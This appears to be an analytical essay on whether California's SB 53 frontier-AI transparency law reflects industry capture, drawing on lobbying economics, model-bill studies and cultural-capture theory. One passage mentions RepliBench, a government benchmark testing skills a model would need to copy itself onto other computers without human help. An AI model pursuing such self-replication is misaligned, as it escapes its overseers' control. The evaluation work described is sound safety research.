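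The working group's report is the best of these benchmarks. Its members finished it before Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill, it is specific enough to contradict the final text in places, and both the governor and the bill's author accepted it. There is some doubt about its independence, since Anthropic (2025) described the group as made up of academics and industry experts. A critic could also object that a governor who had just vetoed a strict bill was unlikely to appoint people who would recommend another. Even so, the report meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement for a defeasible account of the public interest, except on penalties, where it has too little detail to serve as a benchmark.

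### How the bill changed

SB 53 began as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing. Wiener added the transparency duties on 8 July 2025 but did not require audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), described audits as a key element of the working group's report that the bill had not yet addressed. On 16 July the committee added audits and several other duties. It approved the stronger bill despite renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Legislators weakened the bill in late August and again in the first week of September, changing it so much that the Assembly sent it back to the same committee for a second hearing.

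| Provision | After the July committee hearing | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
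| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summary sent to the state |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Nearly all of these changes reduced the burden on developers, but the lower casualty threshold made the law stricter by bringing smaller disasters within the definition. A change in scope also made the law stricter. The July bill imposed no duties on developers below the revenue threshold, but the enacted law requires even the smallest frontier developer to publish basic information and report incidents.

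Whether legislators removed the audits or declined to add them depends on which draft is the starting point. Wiener's text of 8 July had no audits, and neither does the law. Someone alleging capture therefore needs a fixed benchmark and not just an earlier draft, which may have been a bargaining position. The working group called for third-party assessment, but SB 53 leaves it to the developer. A company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and disclose how far they took part, but it may use none. The usual practical objection to requiring audits is that few qualified auditors exist, and the committee had already allowed for this by delaying the requirement until 2030. Nobody has publicly explained why legislators then dropped it.

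The whistleblower change also departs from the working group's recommendations, though by less than some reports suggested. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the group recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes an engineer on another team who discovers a danger, and a contractor hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses.

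The same investigation concluded that the law generally protects employees only after somebody has been hurt, unless they correctly predict a catastrophe. The statute does not support this. A covered employee may report activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, and needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The incidents involving actual death or injury help define which employees the law covers, and do not limit what those employees may report. A covered employee may also report any breach of the act, such as a company ignoring its own framework. Other employees keep their existing right under California law to report legal violations, but they lack protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

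Other changes are harder to classify. The working group wanted some way to update thresholds, and an annual recommendation to legislators provides one, though it is weaker than giving a regulator the power to amend them. The group favoured oversight of how companies use their own models but also advised care in publishing details of specific vulnerabilities, so sending the state a confidential summary of internal assessments may satisfy its concerns. The lower penalty clearly helps developers, but the group's report contains no standard for judging it.

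On audits and whistleblowers, the law therefore shows the shift away from the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require, and it partly does so on updating the definitions. The law's core, the duty to publish a safety framework and follow it, shows no such shift and is close to what the working group recommended.

### Similarity to Anthropic's proposal

Critics who allege capture can also point to the overlap between SB 53's core provisions and the transparency proposal Anthropic published on 7 July 2025. If the proposal were the source of those provisions, that would be evidence of industry action.

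But two documents can resemble each other because both drew on the same earlier work. The earlier work available here included the safety protocols in SB 1047, the Seoul commitments and the working group's report. Wiener amended his bill on 8 July, one day after the proposal came out, which left almost no time to draft from it. The proposal could also have been influenced by the working group's draft and several pending bills, since Anthropic had the chance to read them before it wrote anything.

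A general resemblance can prove little about whether legislators copied a company. Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that legislators copied the company and that both used common sources. Copying would produce this much overlap perhaps 95 percent of the time, and common sources might well produce it 90 percent of the time, because everybody was discussing the same few ideas. Observing the overlap should then raise the reader's estimate of the probability of copying from 50 percent to about 51 percent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)). The figures are illustrative, but the result will be similar whenever the evidence is about equally likely under both explanations.

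Overlap between a law and an industry proposal is more informative when the shared detail is unusual, particularly if the common sources lack it. The best example in SB 53 is the revenue threshold. Anthropic suggested about $100 million on 7 July, the bill of 8 July had no such threshold, and the committee inserted one of exactly $100 million on 16 July, against the working group's general advice. This is suggestive, but $100 million is a round number that SB 1047 had used for training costs, the committee said it wanted to spare start-ups, and legislators raised the figure to $500 million in September. The overlap with Anthropic's proposal therefore adds very little to the case for capture.

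### Industry action and intent

The late amendments are better evidence, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September that legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, and the opponents were mostly trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Their joint letter thanked Wiener for his recent changes and asked for more, including a 60-day period to correct violations, no special whistleblower rules for AI, and duties based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. The enacted law grants none of those three requests, so the associations won a good deal but far from everything they wanted.

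The most direct testimony concerns whistleblowers. Gandhi, whose group co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies, which he did not name, had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm to their reputations and finances if protected insiders revealed proprietary information. Gandhi was close to the negotiations, and he described companies seeking the same kind of change that legislators made. He also accepted much of the companies' reasoning, so he had no obvious motive to accuse them.

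The positions of individual developers are less revealing:

- Anthropic gave Wiener's office "technical assistance", according to his spokesman, and employed a Sacramento lobbying firm. It endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. But Anthropic also asked in its endorsement for developers to disclose more detail and for regulators to have the power to update the rules, and the amendments had just weakened the bill on both points. It did not mention audits.
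- OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking the state to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with its own law. The final act allows something similar, but only for incident reporting, and only where the state's emergency services office finds a federal standard at least substantially equivalent. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's letter led to the clause.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched a political fund to resist AI regulation, the San Francisco Public Press reported. That demonstrates hostility to regulation in general but does not connect the company with any change to SB 53.
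- Google took no public position.

The same standard applies to each of them. Anthropic had more contact with the bill's author than the others are known to have had, so it is reasonable to investigate. This contact does not prove that Anthropic sought the narrowing, and its public requests suggest the opposite on two provisions. However, its private requests may have been different, and the content of the technical assistance is unknown.

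Other people may also have wanted a narrower bill. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics as well as technology companies. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so Wiener had good reason to offer a milder one to get his signature, regardless of what companies said. If industry pressure also influenced Newsom, it would have contributed indirectly, but showing that would require separate evidence.

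Carpenter and Moss wrote at one point that capture requires an industry to "actively and knowingly push regulation away from the public interest". Read strictly, this would excuse any lobbyist who sincerely believed that protecting trade secrets was good for everyone, and few lobbyists would admit to believing otherwise. Their formal standard is easier to apply because it requires only that the industry acted and intended to obtain the shift in policy. The trade associations meet this standard in their letters, as do the companies in Gandhi's account.

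On the easier reading, the whistleblower amendment nearly meets the whole standard. It departs from expert advice, it favours developers, and a participant has described companies pressing for protection from the risks that broad whistleblower rights would create. The case for capture on audits is weaker because it rests on the committee's general remark about opposition and the industry's known objections to the July bill. Capture has not been shown for the law's core duties, since the working group recommended much the same duties.

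These are single decisions on one bill, whereas the definition requires a consistent or repeated pattern. Carpenter and Moss also thought weakening by elected legislators was less likely to count as capture than weakening by an agency, because voters can remove legislators. This argument is weaker here because voters mostly cannot find out who asked for what. If the amendments do amount to capture, anyone who thinks compulsory disclosure is better than none would consider it the weak kind, because the law still gives the public information and enforceable promises that it would otherwise lack.

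Wiener said soon after the bill passed that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his staff declined to say who had taken part. When the Public Press asked for records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that permits but does not require withholding them. Those communications are the most likely place to find out which companies, if any, asked legislators to drop the audits.

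## The case for relying on developers' expertise

Anthropic gave Senator Wiener's office "technical assistance" on SB 53, and a legislator writing about frontier models has good reasons to accept such help. Few people have built these systems, and the same small staff must also deal with housing, water and schools. The argument for relying on developers has four premises:

1. Good rules for frontier AI depend on technical facts.
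2. Only developers hold those facts.
3. Developers will reveal them accurately enough to be useful.
4. Lawmakers can filter out the parts of the advice that serve only the developer.

### How much of a law is technical

Some clauses of SB 53 depend on technical facts. To set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a drafter needs to know how much computation existing models took to train and how closely capability follows computation. Setting a deadline for reporting incidents requires some idea of how quickly a company can detect and investigate one.

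Other clauses depend on judgements that engineers have no special authority to make, such as how large a fine should be, how many deaths make a disaster catastrophic, or whether a contractor deserves the same protection as an employee. Several of the late amendments that most favoured developers, including the lower penalty and the narrower whistleblower protection, concerned such questions. The dropped audit requirement was partly a technical matter, because it depended on whether there would be enough qualified auditors by 2030.

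Legislators can also choose a kind of law that takes less technical knowledge to write. A safety standard, such as a limit on how much a model may help a novice make a pathogen, requires lawmakers to know what the available tests measure and how far to trust the results. A transparency law leaves those judgments to the developer and collects information for later use. The case for expert help is therefore stronger for a federal power to block dangerous models than for a disclosure statute like SB 53.

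### What only developers know

A drafter's questions have different people who can answer them:

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| What can a model do if its developer uses it internally but has not released it? | The developer, and any evaluator it admits |
| What data, methods and computation went into training? | The developer; outsiders can sometimes estimate the computation |
| Who has tried to steal the model's weights, and did the defences work? | The developer |
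| What would a reporting deadline or a yearly audit cost? | Mainly the developer |
| How should a test measure a dangerous capability? | Universities, non-profit evaluators and government institutes, as well as developers |
| How serious is a particular biological or cyber threat? | Specialists in those fields, many of them in government |
| How can auditors stay independent of the firms that pay them? | Accountants, regulators and scholars of other industries |

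Outsiders have done much of the work on evaluation. In March 2025 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, published a method for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its staff timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and began running them on Inspect, a free testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In April 2025 the institute had also published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without human help.

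University researchers have studied regulation as well as models. In 2025 the three leaders of California's working group and other academics published advice on evidence and AI policy in *Science*. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington measured what evidence companies and others submit when federal agencies ask for comments on AI.

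But outsiders often need a developer's permission to apply their methods to the newest models. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, it had to take OpenAI's answers about how the model was trained largely on trust. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report because the company had shared sensitive information.

Only developers know certain facts about their own unreleased models, training, security and costs. But lawmakers can ask other people about evaluation methods, research on risks and audit practice, and governments can hire some of those people. While a company decides which of its private facts to bring up in a lobbying meeting, a disclosure law such as SB 53 can compel it to report some of them.

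### When a biased adviser is believable

A developer that knows more than a lawmaker, and wants something slightly different, has a reason to slant what it reports. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled how much the lawmaker can still learn when the adviser cannot prove anything and faces no penalty for lying, which economists call "cheap talk". They found that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the adviser in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in.

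Suppose that the right rule for an AI model, t, lies between 0 (the strictest possible) and 1 (the most lenient), and that lawmakers initially think every value equally likely. They want to choose exactly t, and their loss is the square of their error. The developer knows t but always wants a rule 0.1 more lenient, at t + 0.1, and its loss is the square of the rule's distance from that point.

No exact figure from the developer is credible. If the lawmaker believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to the truth. A lawmaker who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the developer would add 0.2, and so on.

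A vaguer message can work. Suppose the developer says "strict" when t is below some cut-off, c, and "lenient" when it is above. The lawmaker's best response is to choose the middle of the range, which is c/2 after "strict" and (1 + c)/2 after "lenient". For the developer to be honest on both sides of the cut-off, it must like these two rules equally when t is exactly c. Its ideal rule at that point, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between them:

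c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2

This gives c = 0.3. The lawmaker chooses 0.15 after hearing "strict" and 0.65 after hearing "lenient". For example, if t is 0.25, the developer prefers 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly says "strict".

When a value is spread evenly over a range of width w, its average squared distance from the middle is w²/12. Without any advice the lawmaker chooses 0.5, and the expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two messages it is

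0.3 × (0.3²/12) + 0.7 × (0.7²/12) ≈ 0.031

Advice still removes more than 60 percent of the expected error when the adviser can lie freely and the lawmaker knows the adviser is biased.

The developer cannot credibly say anything more precise than this. In equilibrium, each range must be wider than the one before by 0.4, four times the bias. Three ranges would have widths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if w is zero. A third message becomes credible only if the bias falls below 1/12, or about 0.083. Once the bias reaches 0.25, nothing the developer says is credible.

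"Strict" narrows the truth to a range of 0.3 and "lenient" only to a range of 0.7, so a lawmaker learns more from a developer's admission against its own interest than from a reassurance. Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that transparency alone was no longer sufficient looks like such an admission. However, the model assumes that the lawmaker knows which way the adviser leans. A leading developer may prefer a stricter rule if the rule would hurt its rivals more, and then its warnings would be less informative than its reassurances.

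The developer also loses when lawmakers cannot trust it. Its expected loss with the two messages is about 0.041. If it could commit to reporting t exactly, the lawmaker would choose t and the developer's loss would be 0.01. An honest developer therefore has its own reason to want outsiders to check its claims.

### A second, opposed adviser

Now suppose that a safety group also knows t and wants a rule 0.1 stricter. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) summarises the relevant result, by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan. A decision-maker learns more from two informed advisers who lean in opposite directions than from one, and under some conditions learns the whole truth. Both advisers also do better than if only one gave advice.

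For example, suppose the lawmaker accepts any figure on which the two advisers agree and, if they disagree, chooses a rule that neither would have lied to get. If t is 0.5 and the group says so, but the developer claims 0.55, the lawmaker cannot tell who is lying and chooses 0.35. The developer wanted 0.6, so it would have done better by telling the truth and getting 0.5. If t were instead 0.55 and the group claimed 0.5, the lawmaker would again choose 0.35. The group would have wanted 0.45, so it would gain nothing by lying, because 0.35 is no closer to that than 0.55 is. The two advisers also cannot agree on a joint lie, because any change in the rule that pleases one displeases the other. Two developers who both wanted a more lenient rule could easily agree on a lie.

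Consulting a second adviser only works if both advisers know the truth. A safety group can contradict a developer about how to design a test, but usually not about how an unreleased model performed on one. On those questions, lawmakers still depend on the developer alone unless an evaluator with access to the model can report independently.

### Checkable facts and reputations

Some advice can be verified. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a theoretical economics paper, contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable, so an adviser can withhold it but not fake it. Lawmakers can then learn from a developer's silence. A developer with an excellent security record will publish it. One with a good record must then publish too, or lawmakers will assume its record is poor, and eventually only the worst performers stay quiet. This requires lawmakers to know that the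 developer has the information, which they may not if nobody outside the company knows that a test took place.

The weight a developer's claim deserves depends partly on whether others can check it. An evaluator with access could check test results, incident logs or training computation, but nobody can check in advance a forecast that annual audits would delay every release by months. Companies tend to make this kind of claim when they oppose a bill.

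Reputation gives lobbyists another reason to be accurate. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued that legislators can usually tell what a group wants from its past testimony, reports and press releases. They thought lobbyists seldom try to deceive legislators, because a lie can ruin a lobbyist's reputation in Congress. But fear of exposure deters false statements better than selective ones. A lobbyist can describe only the most expensive interpretation of an audit clause without saying anything false.

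### Help for allies

Lawmakers might still use slanted advice safely if they could recognise the slant. Their ability to do so depends partly on how lobbyists spend their time. Hall and Deardorff began with the old puzzle of why lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. This makes little sense if lobbying means buying votes or changing minds. The evidence for vote-buying was also weak. A careful study had found that farm groups increased their contributions by only $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill, and by $130 in 1990.

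Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbying is mainly a legislative subsidy, in which lobbyists give free labour, expertise and political intelligence to legislators who already share their aims. Legislators care about many issues but have limited staff time to work on them. A lobbyist specialises in a few issues and can supply the research, speeches and draft amendments that a legislator's office lacks. This help lets legislators do more about those issues without changing their opinions.

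Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time and spends 30 on an AI bill and 70 on everything else. If a lobbyist hands over work that saves ten hours, and the office keeps its priorities in proportion, it will spend three of those hours on AI and seven on other things. The lobbyist does better by offering an hour of help for every hour the office spends on the bill, like a matching grant. If the office responds by spending 40 hours on the bill, the bill receives 80 hours of work and everything else falls to 60.

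The theory predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, ignore their enemies and seldom bother with the undecided. It also predicts that legislators will welcome groups that have useful expertise but no money to give. Anthropic's assistance to Wiener, who already wanted a law on frontier AI, fits the first prediction, and the three advocacy organisations that sponsored SB 53 fit the second.

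If Hall and Deardorff are right, a legislator filters advisers mostly by choosing whom to work with. That protects the legislator against opponents in disguise, but less well against an ally who agrees about the purpose of a bill and not about its details. Yandle made the same point about bootleggers and Baptists. A senator and a developer may both want compulsory safety frameworks, while only the developer cares how the bill defines a "material change" to one. A subsidy also affects which bills move at all. An office that receives good free help with one approach to AI has less time to develop another, even if nobody has persuaded it of anything. (Officials may also come to see the problem as the industry does through status and shared social ties, without receiving any help, which is cultural capture.)

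### Model bills and busy legislators

Researchers can test how well legislators filter industry text by studying "model bills", which interest groups write for legislators to introduce as their own. The best-studied source is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group in which companies and state legislators draft bills together. Companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong, and legislators paid $50. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, said he took ideas home from ALEC meetings to "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

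*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) combined a leaked ALEC scorecard, which listed 231 enactments of ALEC bills in 1995, with a survey from the same year that asked state legislators how they spent their time. States enacted more ALEC bills where legislators spent less time on policy and more on activities such as campaigning and casework. The paper's model predicted 14 enactments in the state where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most. The median state enacted three.

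The pattern also varied with ideology. In the most conservative state, the predicted difference between the least and most professional legislatures was 11 bills. In the most liberal state it was three, which was not statistically significant. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory, in which free text helps legislators who already support its purpose. The evidence covers 49 states in a single year and relies on ALEC's own list of its successes, so it shows an association but cannot establish that lack of time caused the copying. The pattern did hold after Hertel-Fernandez controlled for how many bills each state usually passed, its economy and its citizens' attitudes to big business.

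Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, extended the work to 1995–2013 by comparing nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with every state bill. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from the proposals, less than 1 percent of all bills in each case. Legislatures with few staff, short sessions or part-time members were again more likely to use the proposals.

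In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a broader count of model bills from groups across the political spectrum. Their journalists compared more than 2,100 model bills with nearly a million bills from the states and Congress. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *About this report*, a program looked for shared strings of words and scored each match out of 100, and the journalists counted only scores of 80 or more. They found at least 10,000 copied bills over eight years, of which more than 2,100 became law and over 4,000 benefited industry.

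The count missed unpublished model bills and bills that borrowed an idea in different words. But bills can have matching text without copying, and copying is not always harmful. The National Press Foundation gives the example of seat-belt laws, which are nearly identical in many states.

The interviews are more direct evidence about filtering. Reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew that they had sponsored model legislation, but 20 said they either did not know where the bill came from or had written at least part of it. In Colorado, Senator Jerry Sonnenberg introduced an ALEC bill that made it harder for people with asbestos-related cancer to sue. He relied on a lawyer to explain it and did not know that the lawyer worked for the US Chamber of Commerce. Colorado legislators still filtered the bill out. A Democratic legislator questioned the lawyer about its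 technical language and called it a gift to defendants, and the state rejected it two years running, though twelve other states enacted it.

These studies suggest that SB 53 had better protection than most state laws. California's legislature is one of the most professional in the country. In 1995 its members introduced 41 ALEC bills, the second-highest total, but the state ranked near the bottom for enactments. Committee staff also analysed SB 53 in detail. A small congressional office that receives an entire draft bill from a developer is in a weaker position, especially if outsiders see the text only after a leak, as happened with Anthropic's federal draft.

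### Paid for knowledge or for connections

Companies should pay more for expert lobbyists if lawmakers consult lobbyists mainly for their knowledge, and more for those who know the right politicians if access matters more. Bertrand and colleagues tested this with American federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2008, which named about 37,000 lobbyists. They classified lobbyists who worked on a narrow range of issues as specialists, and those who had given money to a politician's campaign as connected, reasoning that donations indicate contact.

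Reports from outside lobbying firms cost clients about 3 to 5 percent more when the team included a relevant specialist. They cost about 8 to 10 percent more, or roughly $5,000 to $6,300 on an average report of $63,200, when the team included a lobbyist connected to a politician who handled the issue. Lobbyists also tended to follow the politicians they were connected to. When a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, those lobbyists were more likely to start working on defence.

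Bertrand and colleagues found signs that politicians wanted information. About 26 percent of the specialist lobbyists connected to a typical politician belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 17 percent of the non-specialists. Politicians who wanted only favours would have no obvious reason to cross party lines more often for experts, but it would make sense if they wanted accurate advice, because advisers with opposite biases are more informative together. Still, specialists from the opposite party made up only 7.6 percent of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59.1 percent.

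Bertrand and colleagues interpreted the higher premium as showing that connections were scarcer than expertise. The premium does not show that connections had more influence on the law. Legislators may trust information more when it comes from someone they know, in which case both the connection and the information matter. Evidence from outside firms is also an imperfect guide to frontier AI, because developers can send their own engineers to explain technical points. In a later survey, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, Bombardini and Trebbi concluded that researchers still lack a good measure of how far lobbying distorts policy away from the public's interests.

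### Information capture

An adviser can also gain control by supplying too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described how this happens in American agencies, using pollution rules as the main example. An agency that proposes a rule must consider every comment it receives, and nothing limits how much anyone may submit. Courts limit the length of briefs, which forces lawyers to decide what matters, but agencies have no such protection, a problem Wagner called "filter failure". Companies also have a legal incentive to submit everything, in case they later challenge the rule in court.

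As the record grows longer and more technical, taking part costs more. Groups that represent the public usually have little money, and their donors are hard to interest in obscure details, so some groups drop out. The agency then receives a stream of letters, data and threats of litigation from one side, with nobody to point out which parts are wrong or unimportant. Wagner called the result information capture.

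Wagner argued that information capture can occur even when officials are honest and determined to resist it, and when companies do not intend it. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, by contrast, requires intent. Under their definition, a company that submitted 3,000 honest pages because its lawyers were cautious might control the outcome without capturing the agency, though the public would be no better off than if it had.

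The risk is greater under the 2026 federal proposals than under SB 53, which leaves no detailed rules for an agency to write. Federal agencies already ask for comments on AI policy.

### What 2,664 comments contained

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in those comments. They collected 40 federal dockets (requests for comment, with the responses) on AI from ten agencies, containing 13,698 comments. Removing attachments shorter than two pages, near-identical mass mailings and supplementary documents left 2,664. They used a language model to extract every citation and checked its accuracy against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. They sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

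A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table compares the other groups with businesses, adjusting for comment length.

| Type of commenter | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | about 8 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
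| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | about the same |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. Many associations represent the same firms, so Tran and colleagues suggested a division of labour in which companies write from experience and their associations supply the legal argument.

The team found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how much they cited their own work, though it had expected businesses to do so more than others, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 55.8 percent cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8 percent of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When citing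 their own research, businesses did rely more heavily on preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, which made up 64 percent of it, compared with 39 percent for universities.

Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone gave little support to the idea that industry captures AI regulation through information. They also noted that the low rate of citation is inconsistent with companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy, and described those calls as a potential delaying tactic.

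The findings support the claim that lawmakers can get technical evidence from outside the industry, but they are weaker evidence against information capture than they first appear. Wagner's theory concerns the volume of information, but the comparisons hold comment length constant and leave out supplementary reports, which might contain much of that volume. Counting citations also misses information that only developers have. A company that describes its own security costs or unpublished test results has nothing to cite, so a comment with few references could still contain facts that no university could supply or check. The business category covers all companies that commented on AI, only a few of which are frontier developers.

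Tran and colleagues could not say what effect the comments had, because many of the dockets have not yet led to regulation. They also described industry's advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media as "enormous". Anyone, including rivals and critics, can read a public comment, so its author has a reason to be careful. The advice that Anthropic gave Wiener's office, and the draft bill it circulated in Congress, went to a few people in private. A comparable study of that advice would need the letters, emails and marked-up drafts.

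## Cultural capture

Public comments like those Tran and colleagues studied show what companies and others told officials, but not why officials believed one adviser over another. Law professor James Kwak offered one explanation in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. He argued that officials sometimes adopt an industry's view because they identify with its people, look up to them or know them socially, without anyone having to pay or threaten them. He called this cultural capture.

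### Bank regulators before 2008

Kwak began with the two decades before the financial crisis, when American regulators repeatedly took positions that banks favoured. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, claiming that its credit card late fees broke state law. While the case was under way, the federal agency that supervises national banks proposed a rule classifying late fees as interest. Under federal law, the fees would then be subject only to the rules of South Dakota, where Citibank based its card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the agency and Citibank won.

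The rule suited the banks, but it also had a respectable justification, since sparing banks fifty different sets of fee rules might make credit cheaper. Kwak conceded that many of the period's decisions were defensible on what people knew then, so they would be hard to classify as capture on Carpenter and Moss's definition. He asked instead why officials kept settling contested questions the same way, and suggested three channels of influence:

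- **Identity.** People favour members of their own group, even when an experimenter has formed the groups at random. Before 2010 no federal agency had consumer protection as its main job, so bank supervisors tended to think of themselves as guardians of an efficient financial system. When staff from the new consumer bureau visited a large bank that year, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of them. "No, I'm one of you," replied the visitor, who worked for the bank's existing regulator.
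- **Status.** People defer to those they admire, including on subjects where the admired person has no special knowledge. In one experiment, players made higher offers in a bargaining game to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars", in effect at random. Finance had wealth, glamour and Nobel prizewinners, and a regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a risk model could still see that famous economists endorsed it.
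- **Relationships.** People find it harder to act against those they see regularly. The chairman of the agency that regulates derivatives said in 2011 that, of 475 recent meetings, probably more than 90 percent had been with larger institutions or corporations.

Kwak did not think these channels were the main cause of deregulation. Academic economics, think tanks and the election of presidents who wanted looser rules all contributed. He expected cultural capture to matter most where an industry has high status and a social purpose that officials can share, where its members have many social ties to officials, and where the issues are too complex for officials to judge the arguments easily. Frontier AI appears to meet all these conditions.

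### Bribes, jobs and good arguments

An official may side with a company for several reasons that look the same from outside but differ in what would change the official's mind.

| Influence | Why the official agrees | What would change the official's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | Money or a gift | A better offer, or fear of prosecution |
| Prospect of a job | Hope of future employment | Losing interest in the job, or a rule against taking it |
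| Evidence | The argument is convincing | Better evidence |
| Cultural capture | The official trusts, admires or likes the person making the argument | A change in whom the official trusts |

The revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry, can work in two of these ways. A regulator may go easy on a firm in the hope of working there, or may trust the firm's lobbyist because the two used to share an office. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, and Kwak thought this movement affected even people who were not tempted by industry jobs.

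Cultural capture is harder to distinguish from honest persuasion. Giving an expert's word extra weight is often sensible, since an engineer who has trained a frontier model probably knows more about training than a legislator's adviser. It becomes a problem when respect earned on one subject carries over to another. Kwak cited a society in which people give more weight to great turtle hunters' views on public affairs. The equivalent in AI would be deferring to a leading engineer on how large a fine should be.

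Cultural capture can happen without anyone planning it, but Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent. A company that cultivates officials to win them over would meet that requirement, while one whose staff happened to go to university with those officials would not, even if the effect on the law were the same. Kwak therefore treated cultural capture as one way capture can come about, and accepted that not every case would count as capture in the strict sense.

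### The three channels in frontier AI

The early evidence on AI comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, who held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. These came up most often:

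| Mechanism | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management: choosing which facts to release or withhold | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Media capture: influencing journalists and their coverage | 7 |

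These figures measure how many experts thought a mechanism was important, not how much it changed any law. The sample was small and not random, the list may have prompted some answers, and only two interviewees were current or former congressional staff. Interviews are particularly weak evidence of cultural capture, because a captured official would sincerely report having followed the evidence. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many worried about the industry's influence.

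Identity had the least support of Kwak's three channels. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as bank supervisors had with banks. At that time the United States had no specialised AI regulator whose staff could have identified with the industry. National loyalty may be a better candidate for this kind of influence, since interviewees described lobbyists in Europe appealing to national interests to get easier rules for local companies.

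There was more evidence about relationships. Interviewees mentioned private dinners, and one said a major AI company had a larger voice in policy debates because of one executive's many friendships. People also moved between government and industry. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

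People in industry and academia develop some policy ideas together. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed a global market in regulation, arguing that governments could not keep pace with AI. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, while Gillian Hadfield was a legal scholar. Such a collaboration can improve a proposal but makes it hard to tell whether an idea came from industry or academia. Governments that bring in company staff face a similar difficulty. In a policy brief for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, von Knebel observed that secondments, or temporary staff exchanges, build expertise but raise concerns about the revolving door.

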